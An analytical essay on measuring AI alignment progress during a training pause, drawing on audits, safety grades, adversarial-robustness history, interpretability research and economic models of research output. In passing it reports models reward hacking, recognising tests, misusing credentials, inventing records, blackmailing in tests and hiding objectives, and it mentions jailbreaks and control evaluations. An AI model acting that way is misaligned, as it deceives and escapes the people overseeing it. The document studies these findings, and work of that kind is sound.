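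A metric can also become less reliable when developers aim at it. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes Leike, who is pleased to have "an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Developers who repeatedly adjust a model until its audit score improves may fix the underlying fault, or only the cases the auditor finds.

During a pause there would be no new releases to compare. If the pause agreement allowed retraining for safety, researchers could retrain copies of the frozen model and audit them again. Otherwise, they could improve only the filters and monitors around it. A model that starts at 1.4 on a scale where 1 is the best score also has little room to improve. Two years of progress in auditing could even make an unchanged model look less aligned, because researchers would find and test for more of its problems. OpenAI's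 auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records, and the company turns confirmed discoveries like these into new tests.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The top grade in the first edition, in 2024, was a C, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces an IEEE Spectrum article.

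Only four of the index's 37 indicators concern existential safety, and no company got higher than a D+ on them. Ten concern information sharing, where the best grade was a B+. The overall scores combine technical work with governance and transparency, and they don't certify how safely any model behaves, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

Grades like these don't rise just because models improve. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development while their models grew more powerful. The grades could also change during a pause, but a company could raise its own without any new research by publishing more documents and restoring old promises. They are reasonable for comparing companies' conduct, but they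 are a poor way to estimate what a thousand researchers would discover.

### Expert judgement

The committee could instead ask experts how far alignment research has come, but their answers vary widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, however, argues that the faults of current models would eventually be catastrophic if nobody fixed them. A drop like Dalrymple's is also hard to use as a measure of research, because he may have learned that the problem was always easier than he thought, in which case each researcher-year may have achieved no more than before.

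A narrower question might get more consistent answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores.

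The best AI model, Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. All the other models scored within the range of chance, and Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort.

The human figures matter more for the baseline. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Restricting the data to confident judgements made after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and the remaining filters raised it to 77%. The 77% figure therefore describes the pairs on which experts should find it easiest to agree.

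A simple model shows what such agreement could mean. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% implies that p is about 0.87, agreement of 68% implies 0.80, and agreement of 53% implies 0.62. Large panels can make up for this noise. If 25 researchers were each right 62% of the time, their majority would be right about 90% of the time.

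That calculation is probably too optimistic, because all ten researchers came from MATS or Constellation, and people who trained in the same programmes may share the same mistakes. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues analysed, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and a larger panel would help with those. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise. A further 21% came from different views on how much importance, novelty and tractability matter, which adding judges wouldn't settle.

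Experts might agree more if they had longer to think. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. Finished results might also be easier to judge than proposals.

Expert judgement can at least pass both tests. A careful judge can discount gains that came from a stronger model and recognise a good result about a frozen model. But a comparison only ranks the research. If the experts all agreed that this year's research was better than last year's, the committee still wouldn't know whether the remaining work would take five years or fifty.

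Some parts of alignment have more exact measures. Leike says that control, which means limiting the harm an untrusted model can do, can be measured with automated attacks, and that methods for supervising stronger models can be measured by how much of the performance gap they recover. These measures allow estimates for particular problems. To combine them into one total, experts would have to judge how much each problem contributes to the danger.

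### When every proxy improves

In a hypothetical five-year pause that goes well on every measure, safety's share of machine learning papers doubles and reward hacking falls to zero on every public benchmark. Audits find nothing wrong with the frozen model, all the leading companies earn an A, and expert panels strongly prefer the newest research. Training then resumes, and the next system is far more capable than the frozen one.

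The methods behind these improvements relied on people being able to read what a model was doing. Leike says researchers currently depend on this to create training data, study transcripts and check progress. Nobody can follow the new system's work, and it detects every test, so it is just as dangerous as it would have been if a company had trained it on the first day of the pause.

The risk would stay exactly the same only if nothing from five years of research carried over to systems that people can no longer understand, which is unlikely. But the proxies would look identical whether half of the research carried over or a tenth, because they were all measured on systems that people could still understand.

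Someone who trusts the proxies more could reply that capabilities needn't jump when training resumes. Developers have so far released many versions in fairly small steps and fixed faults along the way. OpenAI's results suggest that test scores predict something about real use, and a model only slightly stronger than the frozen one would probably behave like it in many ways. Leike adds that people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and they could still understand that model's work. They don't need to align a superintelligence directly.

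This is a good reason to keep measuring and to restart in small steps. A fall in reward hacking during the pause would be evidence that the next model will cheat less, though OpenAI warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The committee could not use that fall to work out what fraction of the whole alignment problem people had solved.

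## How fast human researchers moved on two safety problems

Without a way to measure alignment as a whole, the committee could look at how fast people made progress on comparable but narrower safety problems, which forecasters would call a reference class. Two are useful because people did most of the work before AI systems could help much: stopping tiny changes to a picture from fooling an image classifier, and working out what a neural network computes by looking inside it. Only the first has ever had a public score, which has been available for years.

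### Robustness to small changes in images

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 researchers discovered that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of a tabby cat that a classifier labels as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini, a security researcher, cares about even harmless errors like this one because they are simple examples of a general problem, which is that a system can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail when someone is trying to make it fail.

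Much of the work on defences used the same small test, CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images a classifier still gets right after a standard set of attacks has searched for a change to each image that makes the classifier get it wrong. The attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An undefended classifier gets about 95% of the original images right and none of the attacked ones.

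The main defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered images. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average error on the original images small. Adversarial training minimises this instead:

average over images of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier with parameters θ, and L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The maximum selects the worst allowed change to each image, so the classifier is trained on the hardest cases.

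For years it was difficult to tell which defences worked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called progress on defences comparatively slow and found that other researchers quickly showed most of them had been evaluated incorrectly. In response, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ran the same attacks on every classifier. This test can still overstate robustness. One 2024 entry would have taken first place with 75.3%, but a closer evaluation lowered its score to 73.1%.

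The table shows the best score up to each year. The last column covers only classifiers that used no extra data, going by the marks on the leaderboard and on an older copy that Carlini posted. Synthetic images don't count as extra data.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Best without extra data |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2018 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 57.1% |
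| 2021 | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 2026 | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The best score rose by 7.3 points a year from 2017 to 2020, then by 2.0 points a year until 2024. In the talk, Carlini recalls being fairly optimistic in 2020, when the trend pointed to about 90% by 2024. That would have been a gain of 24 points in four years, but the actual gain was eight. A committee planning a four-year pause from the same trend would have expected three times as much progress as researchers made.

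The column without extra data tells a different story. It rises by 4.4 points a year until 2020 and by 4.1 points a year from then until 2024, so a straight line drawn in 2020 would have been almost exactly right. The best classifiers of 2019 and 2020 had got ahead by using more photographs, and it took the others until 2021 to nearly catch up by generating synthetic ones. Much of the slowdown after 2020 is therefore the end of a one-off gain. I would not lean too hard on either line, though, because

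 neither separates better defences from bigger budgets and better image generators. The 2023 record used 50 million synthetic images and the 2024 record used 300 million. Researchers working on other problems had built the generators, and a pause might have stopped that kind of help.

A perfect score is out of reach. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who hold the record, showed people the altered images that had fooled their best classifier. They estimated that people would score about 90% on the full test, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. The record is therefore about 16 points below human performance, a gap that would take eight years to close at two points a year.

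More computing power alone won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves also level off near 90%, and they imply that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times the just over 10²¹ used to train the record model.

The number of papers grew much faster than the score. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, linked to more than 1,000 papers on the subject. The full list had 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, and a classifier that Waseda University trained on the list found another 2,806 by September 2026. Between the 2019 and 2025 counts, the best score rose by 14 points, or one point per 900 papers or so, though most of those papers weren't trying to raise this score.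 Many are about attacks or other kinds of data, and the leaderboard has only 98 defended classifiers. Nobody has counted the researcher-years behind the papers, so the record shows progress per calendar year but not per researcher.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judged that progress had been slow even on "toy" problems like this one, which remained largely unsolved after a decade. Carlini is one of the paper's four authors, so its verdict is not independent of the talk. They expect language models to be harder still, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type, and people still find worse failures than automated searches do. They accept that newer models may be harder to fool in typical cases, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Gray Swan's 2026 results are consistent with this view, since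 attackers still succeeded against the best model, though rarely.

The image problem is still unsolved in 2026. An April copy of the leaderboard ranks the 2024 classifier first, as does the June paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The two years without a gain may partly reflect a lack of interest, since much of the field has moved on to language models.

### Reading what a network computes

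Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI traced small groups of connected neurons in an image classifier. One group recognised cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic extended the approach to language models with at most two layers. In 2022, a team at Redwood Research identified 26 components that GPT-2 small, a real but modest-sized language model, uses to predict which of two people will be named next in a sentence.

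These studies took a lot of manual work, and single neurons were often hard to interpret. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. From 2023 many researchers put their hopes in sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

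Each d is a pattern of activity, called a feature, that ideally stands for one concept. Each a is the strength of a feature, and training pushes nearly all of these strengths to zero for any given input. In October 2023 Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from a one-layer model. By May 2024 it had trained an autoencoder with 34 million features, about 8,000 times as many, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

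Google DeepMind also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In April 2024 its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale them up and to study how they work. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders covering every layer of two of the company's open models, because few outside groups could afford to train their own.

About a year later the team changed its mind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to detect something as subtle as deception, they should already make some practical task easier. They tested the autoencoders on recognising harmful requests, using kinds of jailbreak absent from the training examples.

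For comparison, they used linear probes, a much simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

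The team deprioritized basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. It didn't abandon autoencoders, which had helped it find flaws in its own data, such as formatting differences that revealed which requests were harmful. Smith and colleagues also warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one.

Later results have mostly supported the change of direction. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting poor data. Two of those researchers had also worked on the DeepMind study. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may differ from that data, but researchers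 can't run the same test on a real model because nobody knows its true features.

Interpretability has still proved useful in audits. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

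Later that year Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal activity linked to the model recognising that it was being tested, suppressed it, and saw somewhat more misbehaviour in some cases. Reading transcripts alone could not have shown that. But the method was still well short of reliably detecting most model problems, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was aiming for by 2027.

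### Which record a pause would resemble

During these years, the models that interpretability researchers wanted to understand kept changing. In a pause, alignment researchers could study one frozen model for years, much as robustness researchers kept returning to CIFAR-10. But like interpretability researchers, they would still lack the kind of score that robustness researchers used to measure progress. The model would also stay fixed only until training resumed, when their methods would have to work on a stronger one.

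The lack of a score matters because researchers can spend a long time on the wrong approach. If a one-year pause had begun in April 2024, the DeepMind team might have spent it scaling up autoencoders and ended it by deciding to work on something else. Learning that an approach is disappointing is progress, but a committee that judged the work by counting features would have seen only success until the last month. Carlini says that checking an image defence takes two days and that probably nobody knows how to do the same for a language model. The DeepMind test suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare every new method with a simple one early on, using a practical task.

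Robustness may be part of alignment as well as a comparison for it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found at least some risk of exploitation in every alignment approach it considered. Its main concern is the helper systems that shape the main model's alignment. If the main model can fool them, it may learn to do that instead of what people want. If robustness is part of alignment, the slow progress on images is direct evidence about part of what researchers would have to achieve during a pause.

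There may be ways around this. FAR.AI also proposes methods that keep working when a helper makes mistakes, and Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving robustness first. The slow record is most relevant to work that must withstand a determined opponent. Researchers have sometimes moved much faster when the aim was better behaviour in ordinary use. For example, simple changes to training nearly eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's tests.

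### Whether hindsight chose the examples

A sceptic could say that people remember image robustness because progress stalled, and sparse autoencoders because a leading team changed its mind about them. Fields chosen before their results were known might show faster progress.

In 2021, a forecasting contest paid forecasters for accurate predictions of progress on CIFAR-10 robustness and three benchmarks of general ability. They expected robust accuracy to reach 70.4% by June 2022, but the record was 66.6%. Scores on the other three benchmarks all beat the forecasts. The organisers chose the robustness benchmark beforehand, so the shortfall can't be explained by someone picking a slow benchmark in hindsight. However, this comparison covers only one year, and the robustness record rose by 4.5 points in 2023.

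Sparse autoencoders also look like a fair choice. DeepMind's team made them its main project in 2024 because they seemed promising, and a committee choosing research for a pause would have to choose on the same basis.

The sceptic's stronger objection is that the comparison leaves out other alignment work. In 2017 researchers used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. By 2022 OpenAI was using the same basic method, training on human feedback, to make language models follow instructions. People preferred one such model's answers to those of a model without this training that was more than 100 times its size. With the release of ChatGPT later that year, the method had gone from a toy problem to a product with millions of users in five years. Early theoretical alignment work, which had no powerful models to experiment on, could also be added to the comparison.

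Adding human feedback to the reference class would raise the estimate of what people could do in a pause. But companies had a commercial reason to develop the method because it also made their products more useful. It also worked so well partly because the underlying language models had become far more capable in those five years. A pause would stop such gains in capability and perhaps reduce the commercial incentive.

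## Why adding researchers does not speed progress in proportion

Papers on fooling image classifiers multiplied much faster than the defences improved. Much older fields show a similar pattern. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

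Researchers may be getting in each other's way, or the remaining problems may be harder. The committee needs to know which explanation is right, because crowding mainly reduces the benefit of hiring many people at once, while harder problems slow progress regardless of how many researchers there are.

### The research production function

Growth economists usually separate these two effects with one equation:

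dA/dt = a · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of results so far, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. L is the current number of researchers, and a is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding, and φ (phi) describes how existing results affect the search for new ones.

Adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally because people duplicate each other's experiments, queue for the same computers and spend time finding out what everyone else is doing. This can be modelled by making research speed proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, speed rises with the square root of the staff, so research goes twice as fast with four times the staff and ten times as fast with a hundred times the staff.

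Crowding also means that researcher-years aren't interchangeable. At λ = 0.5, 2,000 people working for one year get half as much done as 500 people working for four, because the larger group works twice as fast but has a quarter of the time.

The other exponent, φ, describes how earlier results affect the pace of new research. If φ is above 0, earlier results make research easier, for instance by providing better tools. If it is below 0, each discovery takes more work than the last because the easiest ones have already been made. As long as φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers can't keep the stock of results growing by the same percentage every year.

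To see what that does over time, let E be cumulative effort adjusted for crowding, so that each year adds L^λ to it. The equation then becomes

dA/dE = a · A^φ

Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up from a starting point of no effort and no results gives, for any φ below 1,

A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) · a · E

Each doubling of E therefore doubles A^(1−φ), which multiplies A by 2^(1/(1−φ)). That multiplier is 4 if φ is 0.5, 2 if φ is 0, and about 1.4 if φ is −1.

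This makes doublings of cumulative effort a natural unit for alignment, where nobody agrees on how to measure A. Using a different scale, such as the square of A, would change the multiplier, but the multiplier would still be the same for every doubling. However, a field with 2,000 researcher-years behind it needs another 2,000 for its next doubling and 4,000 for the one after that, so with a constant staff, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

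### Estimates of the two exponents

The exponents are hard to measure because in most fields the number of researchers and the stock of results have both grown steadily for decades. If researchers increase at a constant rate, the equation implies that results eventually do too:

growth of A = λ × growth of L / (1−φ)

History therefore reveals the ratio of λ to 1−φ but not either number alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies the equation to the economy as a whole, describes this difficulty and settles on λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4. With the number of researchers growing by 4% a year, these values give productivity growth of 1.25% a year. Other pairs fit equally well:

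| λ | φ | Productivity growth per year | Speed-up from suddenly quadrupling the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | 1.25% | 4 times |
| 0.75 | −1.4 | 1.25% | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.25% | 2 times |

The choice of row matters to a committee because a pause might bring in many new researchers within a year or two, and the rows would then give very different results. An economist who expected past trends to continue could use any row.

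Fields also differ a lot. If chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, and there was no crowding, φ for chips is about 0.8. Each doubling of cumulative effort would then have multiplied chip density almost 30 times, compared with a multiplier of only 1.3 for the economy, at φ = −1.4. Chip research has been very productive, even though it has needed ever more people.

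Alignment research probably resembles AI software research more than it resembles research in the economy at large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same equation to AI software, with values that put φ at 0.39 or higher if λ is at most 1. That would make the problem of ideas getting harder to find much milder than in the wider economy. But an AI company can check within days whether a new training method makes a model more efficient, and alignment researchers often have no such test.

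Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American companies over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had increased, but that the companies' growth, after accounting for patents, had declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) found that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, although new ideas seemed to make rivals' technology obsolete sooner.

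Patents are a flawed proxy, as safety papers are, because companies can file more of them without learning more. The point about obsolescence is more relevant to alignment. A new method that replaces a colleague's older one is still a gain for the field. The serious loss would come if old methods failed on a new generation of models, and a pause prevents that while it lasts.

### Less talented recruits and crowded literatures

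Research productivity may appear to have declined partly because the average researcher has become less able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the workforce in research tripled over roughly the same period, so total research ability grew about 1.5-fold relative to the size of the workforce, rather than threefold.

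Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability directly, so they infer it mainly from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers who are close to choosing other work are less able than average. They also cite evidence from Denmark that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded PhD enrolment.

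This loss stops once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce. Ekerdt and Wu therefore argue that earlier studies mistook a temporary loss for a permanent one, and their correction reduces 1−φ by a factor of 1.85. The temporary loss is largest while a field is expanding, so it would be largest during a hiring surge at the start of a pause.

Alignment might avoid much of this decline in average researcher ability. Most of the decline that Ekerdt and Wu estimated came from the enormous growth of college education, and a field of about a thousand people is far from running out of talented graduates. If a pause persuaded strong capabilities researchers to switch to alignment, average ability could even rise.

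Crowding can also affect what researchers read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They measured how much the order of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changed from one year to the next. The correlation between successive lists was 0.25 when a subject published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000, so in the larger fields the same papers tended to stay at the top.

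Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Readers with too many new papers judge each one by how it relates to famous work, which discourages authors from straying far from that work. New ideas also compete for attention, and perhaps none keeps it long enough to spread. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, a paper from 1980 that joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest subjects, such papers took less than a year, presumably because papers that didn't catch on immediately never did.

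They also treated a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it instead of the work it built on. The last column below shows the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers per year | Share that disrupt earlier work | Share that are highly disruptive | Highly disruptive papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
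| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If only those papers counted as progress, and if the number of papers grew in proportion to the number of researchers, λ would be about 0.4. But progress also includes careful work that extends earlier ideas, and the share of papers that are disruptive to any degree falls more slowly as fields grow, which would imply a λ of about 0.7. These figures come from comparing fields of different sizes, and Chu and Evans can't rule out other causes.

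### Why a young field might be different

Age is one of those other causes. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe how a small, new field might try various directions until it settles on a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more people. In that case, large fields would look less disruptive because they had matured. Chu and Evans still find an effect of size after accounting for time.

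Alignment is a small, new field. The three big machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 safety papers in eight years, which puts the field near the top row of the table even if several times as many appeared elsewhere. Little alignment research has been done in total, so doubling it would take relatively little work. Tools such as Google DeepMind's free autoencoders may also still make research easier more quickly than running out of easy problems makes it harder.

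A young field may not know how to divide up its work. In a debate about how much alignment research people can do in parallel, one participant argued that someone has to invent a framework for the problem before an enormous number of engineers can implement it and make small improvements. On this view, alignment still lacks that framework, so more engineers wouldn't help much.

Others in the debate thought that researchers would learn more from experiments than from first principles. Training on human feedback supports this view, because it was useful long before anyone had a theory of alignment, and engineers have kept improving it. For such work, λ could be fairly high.

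### From researchers to risk

The equation estimates a stock of results, but the committee needs to know how much the risk falls. One simple model estimates the chance of catastrophe directly from the size of the workforce. Its unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe.

The model assumes that the reduction in risk rises with the logarithm of the number of people working on AI safety. It also assumes that the risk is above 20% to begin with and that 100,000 people would reduce it by 20 percentage points. For N people, this formula reproduces the published result:

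reduction in percentage points = 20 × ln(1 + N) / ln(100,001)

Going from 350 people to 351 lowers the chance of doom by 0.0049 percentage points, so one more career averts 49 microdooms. Doubling the workforce lowers it by about 1.2 percentage points, whether from 350 to 700 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

| People | Total reduction in risk | Microdooms averted by one more career |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 49 |
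| 1,000 | 12.0 points | 17 |
| 4,000 | 14.4 points | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 20.0 points | 0.2 |

The inputs are guesses. Nobody knows whether 100,000 people would reduce the risk by 20 points, by two, or almost to zero, and every figure in the table changes in proportion to that reduction. The number of people needed for the full effect matters less. If it were 10 million instead of 100,000, each doubling of the number of people would still reduce the risk by about 0.9 points.

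The logarithm is also a guess, and it has odd consequences. It implies that the first researcher reduced the risk by 1.2 points, as much as the last 50,000 of 100,000 would, and that the first 350 would achieve half of what all 100,000 could.

The same author tried two other models. The first assumes that risk falls in a straight line, by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 to 10,000 people, which gives 10 microdooms per career. The second assumes that 350 people have together removed 10 percentage points of risk and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The median person then averts 31 microdooms, but the average is 286, which is higher than the figure at the 90th percentile. If the second model is right, whether a pause attracts a few exceptional people matters far more than how many people it attracts.

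The model's biggest fault when applied to a pause is that it leaves out time. It counts people over their whole careers, so it would predict the same benefit from a two-year pause and a 20-year pause if both doubled the workforce. Replacing the headcount with cumulative effort fixes this and makes the model consistent with the research equation. If risk falls in proportion to the logarithm of A, every doubling of cumulative effort lowers risk by the same number of percentage points.

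Someone commenting on a similar estimate proposed this approach and suggested that another doubling of quality-adjusted effort might remove 5 to 10% of the remaining risk. If the risk were 20%, that would lower it by one to two percentage points, close to the 1.2 points from the microdoom model. The agreement is weak evidence, since both numbers are guesses by people from the same community.

### Work that has to happen in order

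All these models assume that adding people always helps at least a little. Some research may have steps that take a fixed amount of time however many people are available. Nate Soares of MIRI calls this serial time and thinks alignment needs a lot of it.

Soares gives a toy model in which solving alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, Soares says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, because only a tenth of them would do the right work, and only half the time. The other 100 researcher-years consist of four pieces that four people can work on at the same time, but nobody can finish a piece in less than 25 years.

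Suppose 184 capable people start on this problem at the beginning of a five-year pause. By the end they have done all 900 years of parallel work and 20 years of the serial work, or 92% of the total. They still need another 20 years to finish the serial work, though a committee that looked only at researcher-years would think the field had nearly finished. Adding ten times as many people would not have changed the result.

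The numbers are made up, but Soares has particular kinds of work in mind. Many people can observe how models behave at the same time. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may require one person to spend years rebuilding the subject, as Einstein did for general relativity. Soares adds that a field sometimes starts with slightly wrong concepts, and a new generation has to learn them before anyone can see what to replace them with. If that had to happen three times, finishing in even 25 years would be fast.

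A critic pointed out that these examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually hard to divide among researchers. Engineering speeds up in wartime, when governments assign far more people to it. Nobody can be sure in advance which alignment work is serial. Parallel experiments might show that a supposedly essential theory isn't needed, or that two of the 25-year pieces are the same problem.

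Research on sparse autoencoders involved both work that had to be done in sequence and work that could have been done in parallel. Google DeepMind's team became disappointed with them after about a year. A team ten times as large would still have had to build good autoencoders before testing them properly, but some members could have started testing them on practical tasks while others were still scaling them up. The sequential work probably took only months.

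People have suggested speeding up serial work by having assistants take over a researcher's chores and keeping experts on call to explain unfamiliar mathematics. This would give the researcher more hours to think and perhaps save weeks of looking things up, but it wouldn't let them do 25 years of thinking in five.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team of skilled people four times as large would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Someone with original ideas who joins the field usually starts a new line of research rather than speeding up anyone else's.

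One answer is that no large project stacks in this sense. Quadrupling the team would cut the time to a quarter only if λ were 1, and even growth economists who are optimistic about adding researchers tend to use a lower value. Soares's description is evidence that λ is below 1 for alignment, but it doesn't show how far below. Four times the staff would work 2.8 times as fast at λ = 0.75, which would make hiring well worthwhile, but only 15% faster at λ = 0.1.

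Separate lines of research also aren't obviously a bad thing. Suppose solving some problem depends on a lucky idea, and one team would take 50 years on average to have it. If ten teams searched independently, one of them would have it in five years on average. The field would solve the problem ten times as fast, even though no team sped up any other.

Adding teams helps less if the idea also takes a long time to develop. If the team that finds it then needs 25 years of work that must be done in sequence, the average wait falls from 75 years with one team to 30 years with ten, and it cannot fall below 25 however many teams there are. Adding teams also helps less if they all pursue the same idea, as many interpretability researchers did with sparse autoencoders.

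A commenter who had worked in both academia and industry suggested setting up 100 or 1,000 small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, and expecting about 1% of them to succeed. If the teams' chances were independent, 100 teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would be almost certain to have one. The larger version would need 1,000 good managers and 4,000 people in all, several times the present field.

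The same commenter gave a reason why researchers' efforts might add up better in a larger field. In the commenter's experience, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers think about a new problem in similar ways and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers make up only 45 pairs, so they probably include no such match. A hundred researchers make up 4,950 pairs, which would contain about five to 25 matches. The early alignment field may have been too small for good partnerships to form, in which case its history makes λ look lower than it would be today.

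### A ceiling on useful researchers

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects that a single value of λ can't describe work that a hundred people can do no faster than ten, because at any λ above 0 the equation allows any speed of progress given enough people. His example, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

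In Trammell's model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and recombining their work, such as better ways of coordinating people and simulators that allow many tests at once. If a field could currently make use of 3,000 people, growing from 1,000 to 3,000 would help, but growing further to 10,000 wouldn't until someone found a better way to organise them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a more gradual possibility, in which people divide up the easiest tasks first, so each group of newcomers finds work that is harder to share.

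Trammell identifies two limits in AI research that also apply to alignment. One is the time an experiment takes, since some computations have to wait for earlier ones. If retraining a model and auditing it takes a month, and each round depends on the last, a two-year pause has room for 24 rounds. More computers would allow more versions in each round but not more rounds. The other limit is coordination, because people have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

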